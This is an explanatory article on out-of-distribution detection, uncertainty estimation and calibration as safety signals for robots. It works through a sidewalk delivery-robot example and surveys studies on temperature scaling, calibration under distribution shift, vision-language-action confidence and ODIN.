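# Out-of-distribution detection, uncertainty estimation and calibration as safety signals for robots

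## What does it mean for a robot to know when its model should not be trusted?

Out-of-distribution detection, uncertainty estimation and calibration are methods for judging how far to trust a machine-learning model's output. They matter in robotics because many robots now act on such outputs directly. For example, one neural network labels what the camera sees, another picks the next movement, and the motors carry it out. Neural networks tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data, but on other inputs they can fail badly, often with no outward sign. A robot "knows" not to trust an output only in the sense that engineers have given it a number, computed alongside each output, that rises when the output deserves less trust, and a rule for what to do when the number gets high.

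Take a small delivery robot that drives on sidewalks. Its camera network labels the ground ahead as sidewalk, road, grass or curb. A policy, meaning a learned rule that maps observations to actions, uses the label to choose a speed.

### From image to fallback

For each camera image, the network computes four raw outputs called logits, one per label. Suppose they are 4 for "sidewalk" and 2, 1 and 0 for the other labels. The softmax formula raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives "sidewalk" a probability of 0.83 and the others 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02.

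A runtime monitor, a component that watches the model while it operates, reduces this to a single score. One simple choice is one minus the largest probability, here 0.17. In the notation of the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), the monitor raises an alarm when *s(x, f)* ≥ λ, where *x* is the input, *f* the model, *s* the score and λ the threshold. (In some methods, low scores trigger the alarm instead.) If the engineers set λ at 0.5, a score of 0.17 raises no alarm and the robot drives on at normal speed.

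A score of 0.64 on the next image would trigger the fallback. The robot might slow to a crawl, stop, call a remote operator or switch to a simpler controller. Using the monitor's signal to permit, restrict or stop a physical action is called gating. Even an excellent score does not help if the threshold is set wrongly or the fallback is itself dangerous.

### Unfamiliar, unsure, miscalibrated

People often confuse out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, uncertainty estimation and calibration. OOD detection means checking whether an input is unlike the training data. Uncertainty estimation means measuring how unsure the model is about its output. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that labels given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Calibration can only be judged over many images, while the other two can be judged for a single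 image.

Suppose the robot now comes to a canal covered in duckweed. No canal appeared in training, yet the network outputs "grass" with 92% confidence. Real networks also give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The problem persisted ten years later in a classroom exercise, where Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on digits and showed it pictures of clothing. Uncertainty separated the two sets well overall, but some clothing still received very low uncertainty.

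The opposite happens where the city has paved the sidewalk and road in the same asphalt. The training data include thousands of such images, so the scene is familiar, but the network outputs 44% sidewalk and 43% road. The network can still be perfectly calibrated, provided that 44% of the labels it gives with 44% confidence are correct.

Measuring calibration also tells engineers little about how a network will handle the canal. They check calibration using averages over many images, and if only one image in ten thousand shows a canal, it barely changes those averages. A badly calibrated network can also be good at detecting unfamiliar images. Suppose a network outputs 99% confidence on every familiar image and 70% on every unfamiliar one, but labels only 90% of the familiar images correctly. A threshold between 70% and 99% would separate the two groups without error.

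*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared confidence filtering with OOD detection on recordings of electrical brain activity. The classifier was right on 80.5% of familiar samples, but on only 67.5% when the test also included recordings with an altered sampling rate. Discarding the least confident samples removed about a tenth of that mixture and raised accuracy only to 69.3%. An OOD detector discarded about half and raised accuracy to 80.7%. On familiar data alone, the confidence filter was more useful, reaching 83.8% against the detector's 80.8%. The study covered only brain signals and one kind of corruption, so the sizes of these effects will not carry over to robots, but confidence filters may plausibly still work better on familiar data and OOD detectors when unfamiliar data is mixed in.

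*When Active Learning Fails* (2025) found that adjusting uncertainty estimates to improve them on familiar data can make them worse on unfamiliar data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should evaluate detection, uncertainty and robustness together, because models still fail confidently when the data shifts severely.

### Ignorance and noise

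Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili would consider both outcomes equally likely in each case, but could resolve only the question about the word by checking a dictionary.

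When the asphalt looks identical on both sides of the sidewalk's edge, the delivery robot's uncertainty about where the sidewalk ends is mostly aleatoric, because more photographs of the same kind will not reveal the edge. Its uncertainty about cobblestones that appear in only a dozen training images is epistemic, and more images of cobblestones should reduce it. The distinction also depends on the robot's sensors. A depth sensor that picks up a two-centimeter step would resolve the asphalt case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two overlapping classes that become separable once the model receives a second feature.

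They also explain that the distinction is useful to an agent that can refuse, delay or gather information, but may not be to one that must answer at once. A robot with a fallback could use it to decide when to creep forward for a better view, as with the asphalt, and when to request more data from its developers, as with the cobblestones.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data removes, is wrong as it stands. The proof can be illustrated with a robot whose training runs all took place on dry days, and whose route crosses painted steel plates that may or may not be slippery when wet. Another million dry runs would not show whether they are, but a single wet run would. The standard mathematical measure classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, yet no amount of data from the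 training distribution reduces it, so the measure and the definition cannot both be right. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from a different distribution removes. For a fleet operator, this means that extra miles on the usual routes may not reduce the uncertainty that matters.

### How the world departs from the training data

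A distribution shift is a difference between deployment data and the data used for training or calibration. Three kinds matter most to the delivery robot.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the relation between input and correct label, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. For example, a robot might drive at night using a network trained on daytime images. Sidewalks look different at night, but their correct label is still "sidewalk".

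Semantic shift occurs when a robot encounters new classes, meaning things for which its model has no label. A network that can only choose among sidewalk, road, grass and curb will mislabel freshly poured concrete.

A change in dynamics alters what a robot's actions do without changing the image or its correct label. If the brakes wear down, for example, a speed that used to be safe now carries the robot past its stopping point. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade, making its learned model of its own motion dangerously inaccurate. A monitor that checks only camera images would miss this, because detecting it requires comparing predicted motion with measured motion.

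Terminology is inconsistent across the literature, so readers should check each paper's definitions. Sinha and colleagues use "label shift" to mean that known classes become more or less common, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the same term for the appearance of a new class. Valdenegro-Toro counts new classes as feature shift, also called covariate shift.

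"OOD detection" usually refers to detecting new classes, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) noted of the mainstream work. A vehicle also needs to detect changes in familiar conditions. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes a detector that flags a bicycle as an unknown concept from one that detects night-time driving, where every category may be familiar but performance still drops. A good benchmark result on new classes is not evidence that a detector can recognize a change in lighting.

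Being in-distribution is also different from being within the specified operating conditions (weather, roads, speeds), which engineers call the operational design domain, or ODD. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is within it but has so few training images that the model may never have learned it.

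### Measuring a score on ten cases

Suppose the engineers collect five images of familiar ground and five of ground types missing from the training data, then compute the score for each image.

| Ground in the image | Familiar? | Score | Alarm at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet concrete | No | 0.71 | Yes |
| Steel plate over a trench | No | 0.64 | Yes |
| Sidewalk and road in the same asphalt | Yes | 0.56 | Yes |
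| Sheet ice | No | 0.53 | Yes |
| Metal grating | No | 0.51 | Yes |
| Sidewalk under leaves | Yes | 0.40 | No |
| Curb in shadow | Yes | 0.31 | No |
| Sidewalk, overcast sky | Yes | 0.17 | No |
| Canal under duckweed | No | 0.08 | No |
| Mown lawn | Yes | 0.03 | No |

The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm. Four of the five unfamiliar images do, so it is 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that raise an alarm, which here is one in five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

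AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Five bad and five good images make 25 pairs. Wet concrete and the steel plate each score higher than all five good images, ice and grating each score higher than four, and the canal scores higher than only the lawn. The bad image therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

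The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate is the share of familiar images that raise alarms when the threshold is set to catch 95% of bad cases. With only five bad cases, reaching 95% means catching all five, so the threshold must drop to 0.08, the canal's score. Four of the five familiar images then raise alarms, a rate of 80%. One confidently mislabeled canal makes the rate this high, while the AUROC still looks passable.

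Published figures need careful reading because many papers count familiar images as the positives. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) does this. Its false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar images are accepted. In the ten cases above, accepting all the familiar images also accepts ice, grating and canal, so the same scores give a false-positive rate of 60% instead of 80%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

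Plain accuracy would be more misleading than any of these. If one image in a thousand shows unfamiliar ground, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. Even a small false-positive rate also produces frequent false alarms when a robot checks images continuously. At ten images a second, a rate of 1% means a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

### Why a robot is harder than a photo classifier

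Benchmarks usually treat test images as independent, but a robot's images come in sequence, and each resembles the one before. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, whereas the weather on a single trip usually stays the same. Errors therefore come in runs. If low sun causes the delivery robot's network to make an error on one image, it will probably cause errors on the next fifty, so averaging the network's scores over those fifty images adds much less evidence than averaging over fifty independent images would.

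A robot's actions also affect what it sees next. If developers collected the training images at walking pace and the policy now drives faster, the images blur and the robot itself has caused a distribution shift. Small errors can also compound, with each one moving the robot into a position slightly less like those in its training data. Agia (2026) argues in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that scores on individual inputs do not fully capture such failures, because they arise from a series of related errors over a whole rollout (one complete attempt at a task).

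Agia therefore counts by rollout. A true positive is a failed rollout in which the monitor raised an alarm at any point, and a true negative is a successful one in which it never did. Because an alarm can count as a true positive even if it comes too late, Agia also reports detection time, the moment of the first alarm. For example, a delivery robot moving at 2 meters per second that starts braking half a second after capturing an image, and slows at 2 meters per second squared, needs two meters to stop. An alarm 1.5 meters from the canal would count as a true positive even though the robot could not stop before falling in. Some monitors are therefore designed to forecast failures. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors that use only past measurements from those that predict the system's behavior and warn of an imminent violation.

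Finally, refusing to act can be dangerous. A photo classifier can simply return "don't know", but a robot, as Sinha and colleagues put it, "must always choose an action", and standing still is one of the choices. In January 2026 a passenger train crushed a food-delivery robot in Miami after it had sat motionless on the tracks for about 15 minutes, according to a witness quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). Futurism's *On the Rails* reported that its operator, Coco, blamed a "rare hardware failure", so a monitor did not cause the stop. But a robot that stopped there because its uncertainty score crossed a threshold would also have been in the train's path.

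## Can a model's stated confidence be made to match how often it is right?

A model's stated confidence can usually be made to match how often it is right on familiar data, and the standard correction takes a fraction of a second to compute. The correction becomes less reliable as conditions differ more from the data used to fit it. It also needs rethinking for robot policies, where being right means finishing a task.

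When a model's confidence matches how often it is right, engineers can calculate a confidence threshold from the costs of its mistakes. Suppose a needless stop costs the delivery robot's operator 1 unit, and driving onto the road by mistake costs 50. Driving on has the lower expected cost only when the chance of a wrong label is below 2%, so the robot should require 98% confidence. If the labels it gives with 98% confidence are right only 90% of the time, each decision to drive on has an expected cost of 5, five times the cost of stopping.

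### Measuring the mismatch

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure. Engineers sort a network's predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and N is the total. For 100 images from the delivery robot, the bins might look like this:

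| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09, so confidence is off by nine percentage points on average. Published studies use from 10 to 100 bins, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

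A model can have an ECE of zero even when its confidence gives a monitor no way to tell correct labels from wrong ones. The network in the table labels 75 of the 100 images correctly, so its ECE would be zero if it output 75% confidence on every image.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalizes such uninformative confidence. It is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

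Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A network that always outputs 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time has a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.19. A second network outputs 95% on half the images and 55% on the other half, and its accuracy on each half matches its confidence. It is equally accurate overall and equally well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.15 because its confidence separates easy images from hard ones. The score is the sum of two terms, one for miscalibration and one for how poorly the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and both must be small for gating.

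### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is temperature scaling. Engineers train the network as usual, freeze it, and run it on held-out labeled images that played no part in training. They then divide every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

For example, a network with three labels (sidewalk, road and grass) might produce the logits 4, 1 and 0 for an image. At *T* = 1, which is the ordinary softmax, "sidewalk" gets a probability of 0.936. At *T* = 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "sidewalk" drops to 0.736. A temperature below 1 would raise it above 0.936.

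To choose *T*, engineers minimize the negative log-likelihood on the held-out images. They take the logarithm of the probability the network gave to each image's correct label, flip the sign, and average the results. A confident error adds a lot to this loss. Suppose 100 held-out images all produce the logits 4, 1 and 0 for "sidewalk", "road" and "grass", and the correct label is "sidewalk" for 74 of them, "road" for 16 and "grass" for 10. The average loss is 0.95 at *T* = 1, 0.75 at *T* = 2 and 0.83 at *T* = 4. The best temperature is close to 2, where the network gives "sidewalk" a probability of 0.736, which nearly matches the 74% of images that show sidewalk. Real images produce different logits, but engineers must use the same *T* for all of them.

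Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network's labels and accuracy stay the same. With only two labels, the ranking of images by confidence also stays the same, and so does the AUROC of any monitor that uses that confidence. With more labels, the ranking can shift somewhat. Temperature scaling therefore makes confidence easier to interpret but does little to make errors easier to find.

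The method comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which found that the accurate image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident, while a much smaller network of an older design was not. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.3%. On ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset with 1,000 classes, it cut a 152-layer network's ECE from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections often did worse. One that learned a full matrix of adjustments raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.5%, because it had too many parameters for the small held-out set.

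Guo and colleagues also partially explained the overconfidence. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident in those labels. In one of their training runs, this late phase cut the test error from 29% to 27% while making the probabilities worse. Their main stated assumption is that the training, held-out and test images all come from the same distribution.

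### When the images change

That assumption will often fail for a robot. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted temperatures on clean images and tested the networks on images corrupted in 16 ways, including blur, at five intensities each. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered the median ECE over these 80 corruptions from 0.127 to 0.049, and the 75th percentile from 0.288 to 0.180. On ImageNet, it lowered the median only from 0.102 to 0.072.

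Scaling still reduced calibration error on corrupted photographs, but the remaining error was often far too large for a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In a separate test on predicting clicks on online ads, with some input features scrambled, scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, degraded least on the images.

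A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the average gap between confidence and accuracy on those images. When images are corrupted, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, which creates a new gap that the fitted temperature does not correct.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that the newest were both more accurate and better calibrated, and that their calibration worsened more slowly under distribution shift. This suggested that poor calibration might become less of a problem as models improved.

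*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), however, found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on clean ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images but had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. Without scaling, the ECE of these models fell as image corruption increased, whereas that of older models rose.

The improvement comes from two errors canceling out. Suppose a model's average confidence is 80% on clean images and its accuracy is 88%. Heavy corruption lowers the accuracy to 55% and the confidence to 57%, so the two nearly agree. A temperature fitted on the clean images would correct the underconfidence by raising confidence everywhere, including on the corrupted images, where the model would then be overconfident. Hekler and colleagues measured something like this in EVA. At the two highest levels of corruption,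 temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and the three other corrections they tried were also harmful.

This direction of error is more worrying for a robot because correcting an underconfident model removes a margin of caution that would have helped in bad conditions. Engineers should not assume their own model behaves this way, because on four medical image datasets the same researchers found instead that convolutional networks (an older type of design) were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of model generation.

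*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure in models pretrained on satellite images. When moderately heavy cloud was added to the test images, temperature scaling barely changed ECE, which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Replacing the final layer with one based on Gaussian processes, which tend to be less certain far from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud while keeping accuracy similar. But none of the three methods in the study fully restored calibration.

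### Object detectors

Robots mostly run detectors rather than classifying whole photographs. A detector outputs boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence. Detection ECE compares that confidence with the share of boxes that match a real object. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) also uses a stricter version, in which a box's score depends on how far it is from its object. A box centered exactly on the object counts as 1, one half a meter off counts as 0.75, and one two meters off counts as 0.

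Both measures cover only the boxes the detector outputs. A pedestrian it misses entirely falls into no bin, so a detector could be perfectly calibrated and still miss half the pedestrians on the street.

This matters because missed objects are a common result of distribution shift. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two earlier studies of driving detectors. In one, Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. In the other, Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated detectors and tested them on foggy street scenes. Recalibration made the detectors' confidence better match the quality of their bounding boxes, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. Both teams chose their thresholds using data from the training distribution, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions.

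Fitting a separate temperature to correct confidence in fog requires labeled images of fog. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that move between environments, describes recalibration without such labels as difficult. It adds that calibration error can differ by class, object size or image region, which a single temperature could not correct even with labels.

Beemelmanns and colleagues instead let the temperature vary from object to object. Their detector represents each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. They fit a density model to the lists from correctly detected training objects, which lets them estimate how familiar a new object is. The temperature for that object is then

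T(z) = T × (1 + γ tanh(s · d))

where *d* is how far the object's familiarity departs from the average on the calibration data, *s* is a learned sensitivity and γ limits the size of the adjustment. With one camera-based and one lidar-based detector, this beat standard corrections both on ordinary driving data and under shifts such as heavy rain or snow. The method in effect adds an OOD score to a calibration method. However, the formula keeps the temperature between (1 − γ)T and (1 + γ)T, so even an extremely strange object can have its confidence lowered only so far.

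### Confidence that a task will succeed

The operator wants to know whether the robot will finish the task, but most robot policies do not output a probability for that. There is also no correct label at each moment to compare a policy's output against.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried a simple substitute on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, represents each action as seven numbers, six for the arm's motion and one for the gripper, and uses a softmax to choose each from 256 possible values. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the seven chosen values and used the result as the policy's confidence in the whole task. They mostly took this confidence before the first movement, when stopping is safest.

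They tested four VLAs in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects, and ran 500 trials on each of its four suites of ten tasks. Adding compressed versions of OpenVLA gave 22 combinations of model and suite. ECE ranged from 0.046 for MolmoAct, on tasks where it succeeded 94% of the time, to 0.381 for OpenVLA on the long tasks of the LIBERO-10 suite, where it succeeded 53% of the time. A high success rate did not ensure good calibration, since UniVLA succeeded on 97% of the Spatial suite but had an ECE of 0.162.

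As a first remedy, the researchers had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction and averaged the VLA's confidence across them. The robot still acted on the original wording. The last column below, calculated from the success rates, gives the Brier score for always predicting the suite's overall success rate.

| Model and suite | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier of the constant forecast |
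|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Paraphrasing cut OpenVLA's ECE by about 24% to 40% but barely changed the other models'. Judged by Brier score, however, confidence after paraphrasing was still a worse forecast than the constant in five of the six cases and only marginally better in the sixth. At least before the first movement, an operator could have predicted success about as well or better by counting past successes.

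For the second remedy, Zollo and Zemel fitted a small correction to the confidence in each of the seven action numbers separately, because ECE differed between them by up to a factor of two. The difference may arise because nearly every demonstration opens or closes the gripper, while some wrist rotations are rare. They fitted the corrections on 20% of the trials and tested them on the rest. Separate corrections consistently beat a single shared one, lowering ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

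They also tracked confidence over the course of each trial. Calibration improved until about halfway through, then leveled off or worsened, probably because the model's probabilities describe only the next movement. After the arm has knocked over a bottle, for example, the policy may still assign high probability to its next motion, although the task can no longer succeed. All of these experiments were in simulation, on tasks like those the models had trained on, so they give no evidence about calibration in an unfamiliar kitchen.

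### Updating the confidence at every step

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, argue that action probabilities need training on task outcomes before they can forecast success. For example, if a policy perfectly imitates people who idly open and close the gripper while the arm moves through empty space, it would give "open" and "close" 50% each. Those probabilities accurately reflect how people's actions vary, but they don't measure the chance of success, because the task succeeds every time.

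Their method trains a separate network to forecast success at every step from everything that has happened so far. This is difficult because the outcome is known only at the end. They score the forecasts with a sequential Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast at step *t* and the eventual outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The best possible forecast under this score follows from a short calculation. Suppose that, given the events so far, the task will succeed with probability *p*, and the network forecasts *c*. The expected squared error is

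p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when *c* = *p*. In reinforcement learning, the expected future reward under a policy is known as its value function. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the value function is exactly *p*. Learning calibrated confidence and learning the value function are therefore the same problem, and researchers have worked on the second for decades.

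One well-known solution is temporal-difference learning. The simpler approach trains the forecast at every step directly toward the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning trains each forecast toward the forecast at the following step, and only the last one toward the outcome:

Loss = Σₜ (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

Here hₜ is the history up to step *t*, *y* is the outcome, and the sum covers every step before the final step *T*. A slightly older copy of the network, f⁻, keeps training stable.

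To see the benefit, suppose a robot that has gripped a mug firmly goes on to succeed nine times in ten, but in one training run it drops the mug. The simpler approach moves the forecast for a firm grip toward 0 because of that one accident. Temporal-difference learning moves it toward the forecast for the next moment, which is about 0.9 because the mug is still secure. With this method, the drop mainly lowers the forecasts for the moments just before it.

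The table gives sequential Brier scores on tasks that were not in the forecaster's training data. Every method listed uses only the policy's action probabilities.

| Policy and robot | Plain average of probabilities | Trained on final outcome | Temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.364 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.532 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.218 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
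| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.282 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

Temporal-difference training scored best in every row, but in the Franka trials it was only modestly better than a constant forecast of 50%. That constant would score 0.25, because half of the trials were successes by design. The plain average was worse than the constant. Giving the forecaster the policy's internal activations improved the Franka score to 0.215.

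The method was less consistent at ranking failures above successes, which an alarm must do. On new tasks with the Franka arm, it raised the AUROC of one activation-based forecaster from 0.57 to 0.68. But on the WidowX arm, the best temporal-difference version reached 0.73, while an existing failure detector reached 0.83. The forecasts also did not transfer between robots. A forecaster trained on OpenVLA in the simulator and applied to the WidowX arm had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing, and a Brier score of 0.413. An operator would have to collect labeled successes and failures again for each new robot and setting.

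Two other papers train confidence on outcomes. *CalVLA* (2026) adjusts the policy so that its action probabilities reflect whether the attempt will succeed. *VLAConf* (2026) first scores how closely the policy's internal state resembles successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to convert that score into a probability. *CalVLA* cautions that ranking failures well is different from being calibrated, and that neither proves that intervening would help.

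### How averaging hides the critical steps

A method that gives a whole run one score must combine values from hundreds of steps, and averaging them can fail badly. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, measured the entropy of OpenVLA's action probabilities, which is low when one value dominates and high when the probability is spread out. On the long tasks of LIBERO-10, the average entropy over a run predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

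A made-up example shows how this happens. One run lasts 300 steps. Its entropy is 3 during 30 steps of fumbling with a handle and 1 during the rest, so it averages 1.2. A successful run with a steady entropy of 1.3 has a higher average and so looks riskier.

Tang and colleagues found that using the highest single value worked even worse than using the average, because successful runs also contain brief, harmless spikes. They instead averaged over a sliding window and used the highest window average as the score. In the example, a 30-step window gives the fumbling run a score of 3. If the successful run had one stray step with an entropy of 6, its score would rise only to about 1.5.

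On LIBERO-10, this change alone raised the AUROC to 0.699, and windows of roughly 2.5 to 4.5 seconds worked best. The full method reached 0.838 by also giving more weight to steps where the arm's commands reverse direction and learning which of the seven action numbers matter most. Settings tuned only on the Spatial suite still gave 0.715 on LIBERO-10, so the gain did not come entirely from tuning to the test tasks.

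Averaging did better on the shorter Spatial tasks, where it achieved 0.845, and Zollo and Zemel likewise found that averaging all the steps so far helped separate successes from failures there. In a longer task, the average includes more uneventful steps, so the few that decide the outcome count for less. Better ranking can also come with worse decisions. On the Object suite, the full method raised AUROC from 0.542 to 0.793, but its accuracy at the chosen threshold fell from 74% to 69%.

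### Calibrated and still confidently wrong

Averages over images can also hide rare cases, such as the canal covered in duckweed. Suppose the delivery robot's network outputs 99% confidence on 100,000 images and labels 99,000 of them correctly. Its ECE is zero, even if ten of the 1,000 errors are canals labeled "grass". Because 99% is above the 98% threshold derived from costs, the robot would be allowed to drive into all ten.

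If a canal and a mown lawn produce the same logits, changing the temperature *T* cannot separate them, because they get the same confidence at every value. Any threshold that stops the robot at the canal also stops it at the lawn. To tell them apart, the robot needs information that the logits do not contain, such as the network's internal features or the output of a second network.

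## How do ODIN, Mahalanobis and energy scores flag an unfamiliar input?

ODIN, Mahalanobis and energy scores all start from an already trained classifier, and each uses information that ordinary confidence leaves out. ODIN changes the image slightly and recomputes the confidence. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the network's internal features are from those of the training images. The energy score depends on the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. In the standard comparison on ImageNet, ODIN and energy detect very unfamiliar images better than ordinary confidence does, but none of the three does better on unfamiliar images that closely resemble familiar ones.

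The miss rates below are the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images through.

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is the one the delivery robot used at the start, one minus the largest probability:

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x)

The maximum softmax probability needs no tuning apart from the threshold, and it adds almost no computation because the network already produces the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it separated familiar images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95.

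It even worked on random noise that a digit classifier labeled with 91% average confidence. The AUROC was 0.90 because real digits usually got still higher confidence.

Detection was much harder when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. For a network trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, which are written more like newspapers.

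### ODIN

In 2017, Liang and colleagues proposed ODIN, which changes this baseline in two ways. It divides the logits by a high temperature, such as 1,000, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence.

A made-up example shows what the temperature does. Suppose an image of a sidewalk produces the logits 6, 4, −6 and −6 for "sidewalk", "road", "grass" and "curb", because sidewalks look somewhat like roads and nothing like the other two. An image of a manhole cover, which has no label of its own, produces 6, 2, 2 and 2. At *T* = 1, the manhole cover gets the higher confidence, 0.948 against 0.881. At *T* = 1,000, the sidewalk does, with 0.2516 against 0.2508. A threshold between these last two values separates the images, although neither value is meaningful as a probability.

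The order changes because confidence at *T* = 1 depends mostly on how close the second-highest logit is to the top one, and the two are close for the sidewalk. At a very high temperature, confidence depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 8.7 for the sidewalk and 4 for the manhole cover. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have larger average gaps and more spread among the remaining logits. For example, a photograph of a dog might get a fairly high logit for "cat" and a very low one for "truck".

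The second change alters the image itself:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here *S* is the largest softmax probability at temperature *T*. The gradient ∇ₓ gives the effect of each pixel on log *S*, and ε is the size of the step, at most 0.004 in their experiments. ODIN then computes the confidence of the altered image x̃. For a small step, the result is approximately

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · Σᵢ |∂ log S / ∂xᵢ|

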